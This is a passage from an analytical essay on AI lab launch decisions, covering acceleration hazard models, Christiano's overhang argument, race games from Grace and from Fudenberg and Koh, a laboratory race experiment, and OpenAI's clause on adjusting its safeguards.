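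In Gan's baseline, speeding up all three labs by 0.15 months adds about 0.9 per cent to cumulative hazard, and a month of ordinary safety research lowers the danger at every later stage by about 8 per cent. On these figures, a launch would offset its added hazard if, by the start of the takeoff, all three labs had learned as much from it as from about three days of their usual safety research. They could plausibly learn that much from a major launch. But the lessons count only if the lab could not have learned them from a restricted release, and if it keeps them to itself, they make only one of the three labs safer.

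A launch can also warn the public. Christiano has argued that governments respond to what AI can visibly do, while the researchers who set the pace already know what it can do. He made what he called a wild guess that sharing information about capabilities does five to ten times as much good by improving understanding as it does harm by speeding up progress. But he was writing about test results, which a lab can publish without launching a product. A launch also lets sceptics try the model themselves.

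Customers also benefit from launches, and in Zhang and his co-authors' model of release dates they benefit so much that labs release too rarely. That model leaves out the acceleration externality, which is the harm or benefit to others from the speed-up a launch causes. If the true harm is near the bottom of the range, their conclusion could easily still hold. But a lab that believes the figures in the 75 per cent case would need very large benefits to outweigh even 0.1 percentage points.

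### Gradual releases and sudden jumps

OpenAI also argues in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence is better than a sudden one, because it gives people and institutions time to adapt and to regulate while the stakes are fairly low. If a lab withheld several generations of models and then released the last, the public would have to adjust to all of them at once.

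Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticised the company's post on safety and alignment for subtly favouring the release of a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence that it poses an immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Such evidence would seldom exist for a speed-up, which is indirect and takes months to show.

Christiano applies the argument to the pace of research. An overhang is easy progress that nobody has made yet, perhaps because few people have tried to build useful agents from existing language models. When money arrives, capabilities jump. A launch that attracts the money earlier uses up the easy gains sooner, so progress is slower afterwards. In 2023 he guessed that speeding AI up by a day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, though he found anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful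 is worth about two days now, because researchers can study the dangerous systems directly and governments pay more attention.

If a share b of the lost time comes back, and each later day is worth v of today's, then losing one day now has a net cost of

1 − bv

days. With Christiano's guesses of 0.5 and 2, the cost is zero. If only a quarter of the time comes back, it is half a day, and if half comes back but later days are worth three times as much, the speed-up does good.

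The speed-up formula contains a similar idea, because 1 − k is the part of the movement that comes back, but it weights early and late days equally. With k at 0.25 and v at 2, Christiano's reasoning would make the example launch beneficial, but only if the time comes back when AI is much more powerful. With GPT-5.2 it came back within weeks, so the later days were worth about as much as the earlier ones. For this kind of pull-forward, v is close to 1 and there is no benefit in trading early days for later ones.

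Other alignment researchers disputed how much time comes back. They replied that using up an overhang means discovering capabilities, and that impressive capabilities attract more investment. If progress is exponential and nothing runs short, moving it ahead by a year brings every later milestone forward by a year, so b is zero. One of their examples was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They believed that a small group had discovered it years before it became widely known, and that the delay had slowed progress. Christiano replied that several people had found it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that it became popular once models were good enough to benefit from it.

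Much of this depends on shortages. If labs buy all the available chips today, their next increase has to wait for new factories, so some of the lost time is regained. But chips are already scarce in 2026, so a launch may not be able to bring much research forward. Christiano's argument also gets weaker as dangerous systems come closer, because a launch then uses up the valuable later days. In 2023 he thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, though less harmful than most people concerned about it believed.

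In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) criticizes the habit of treating any temporary delay as worthless, which she finds in several common reasons for not trying to slow AI down. A lab makes that mistake when it reasons that somebody else would have launched anyway and sets c to 1. If the other launch would have come four months later, the lab has still brought the response forward by four months.

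### Why one lab's restraint may achieve little

A lab that expects its launch to do harm may still doubt that waiting would help, since its rivals can carry on. Whether it should race them depends partly on how dangerous the race is. In one of Grace's games, two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Each player who builds gives up one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that everything is destroyed and both players lose ten units. If that doesn't happen, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. The table gives the average result for the lab, which is one of the two players.

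| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Lab does not build | 0 | −10 |
| Lab builds | −1 | −6 |

The lab does best by copying its rival, as it does whenever the chance of destruction is between 45 and 90 per cent. Below that range a lab gains by building regardless of what its rival does, and above it building is never worthwhile. The payoffs are invented, but the game shows that a lab may race only because it expects others to.

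Gan estimates what one lab can achieve when its rivals choose their own pace. The estimate starts with three labs, each putting half of its computing power into capability research, and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

| Restrained lab's research share (per cent) | Rivals' share in response (per cent) | Chance of catastrophe if one lab holds back (per cent) | Chance if all three do (per cent) |
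|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 35 | 57 | 6 |
| 5 | 44 | 65 | 40 |
| 10 | 46 | 68 | 52 |

A lab that almost stops its research gets 27 per cent of the benefit of a rule binding everyone. That gain of 18 percentage points is not negligible, but few labs would give up their research to get it. Postponing a launch is a far smaller step, and for small changes in one lab's pace, the baseline predicts that rivals neither slow down nor speed up. They would speed up if the prize for winning were smaller relative to what every surviving lab keeps.

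The restrained lab in this calculation doesn't increase its safety research. Grace gives an example in which it does, and half of the benefit passes to the rival. The example assumes that unaligned AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. Even though the rival puts everything into capabilities, the restrained lab's best choice is to put all its effort into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning. So a lab that delays a launch may achieve more if it spends the time on safety work that its rivals can use.

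Rivals also have to know that a lab is holding back. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms in this position. Each can stop developing its technology for good, and the danger lasts only while somebody is still developing. In one example, two firms that are level will keep going until

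β + γ/2 = λ₀e^(κt).

The left side is the proportional gain in profit from a little more progress, where β is the part that doesn't depend on rivalry and γ measures how strongly customers reward a lead. The right side is the danger at technology level t, which starts at λ₀ and grows at rate κ (not Gan's κ). With β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, the firms may continue to a level of 3.5. A firm whose rival had never started would stop at 1.9.

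Those limits hold if each firm sees at once when the other stops. If the news travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster, because a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival is still unaware. They also race until disaster if neither trusts enough that the other would ever stop. Faster news does not always help, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Secrecy was also the weakness of Anthropic's decision to withhold the first Claude.

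In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety advances at a constant speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only when the best model is ahead of safety. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it falls with its rival's. Both firms can keep pace with safety in equilibrium if the danger from racing, expressed as a single hazard rate, is at least (1 − g)(α − β). They can also race in equilibrium if the danger is no more than (1 − g)α. Between those limits, either outcome can persist. Both firms prefer to go slowly together, but neither can achieve that alone. In one example, a firm slightly ahead earns 1.5 per cent less if it slows down alone than if it races.

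Hidden models make this cooperation harder. If a firm's rivals see its progress only when it deploys a model, L months after building it, the firm can race in secret and gain a lead of

(1 − g)L

before they react. With g at a half and a lag of three months, the lead is worth a month and a half of full-speed work. For intermediate levels of danger, the firms can keep to a slow pace only if the lag is short enough. A lab that delays its launches to calm a race may therefore make rivals more suspicious of what it has inside. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work within the lab could shorten the lag without a launch. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators that kind of access, whereas the White House Accord sets no limit on speed.

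People in a laboratory race also respond to each other, though the evidence is weaker than the study's title suggests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

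The data supported neither of the study's preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The clearest result for a launch decision came from an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, in which a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. When both players had just chosen safe development, a player who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. The risk also fell on the player alone, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about how labs respond to shared danger.

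OpenAI's safety policy also allows it to relax its safeguards in response to a rival's launch. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the company had added this option to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it assesses a model's dangers and which protections it requires. The clause applies if another lab releases a high-risk system without similar protections. It doesn't address speed, but weaker requirements could let OpenAI release a model sooner. A rival planning to launch a dangerous model should therefore consider the effect on OpenAI's safeguards as well as its schedule. The rival can avoid giving OpenAI this reason to relax its safeguards by launching with similar protections.
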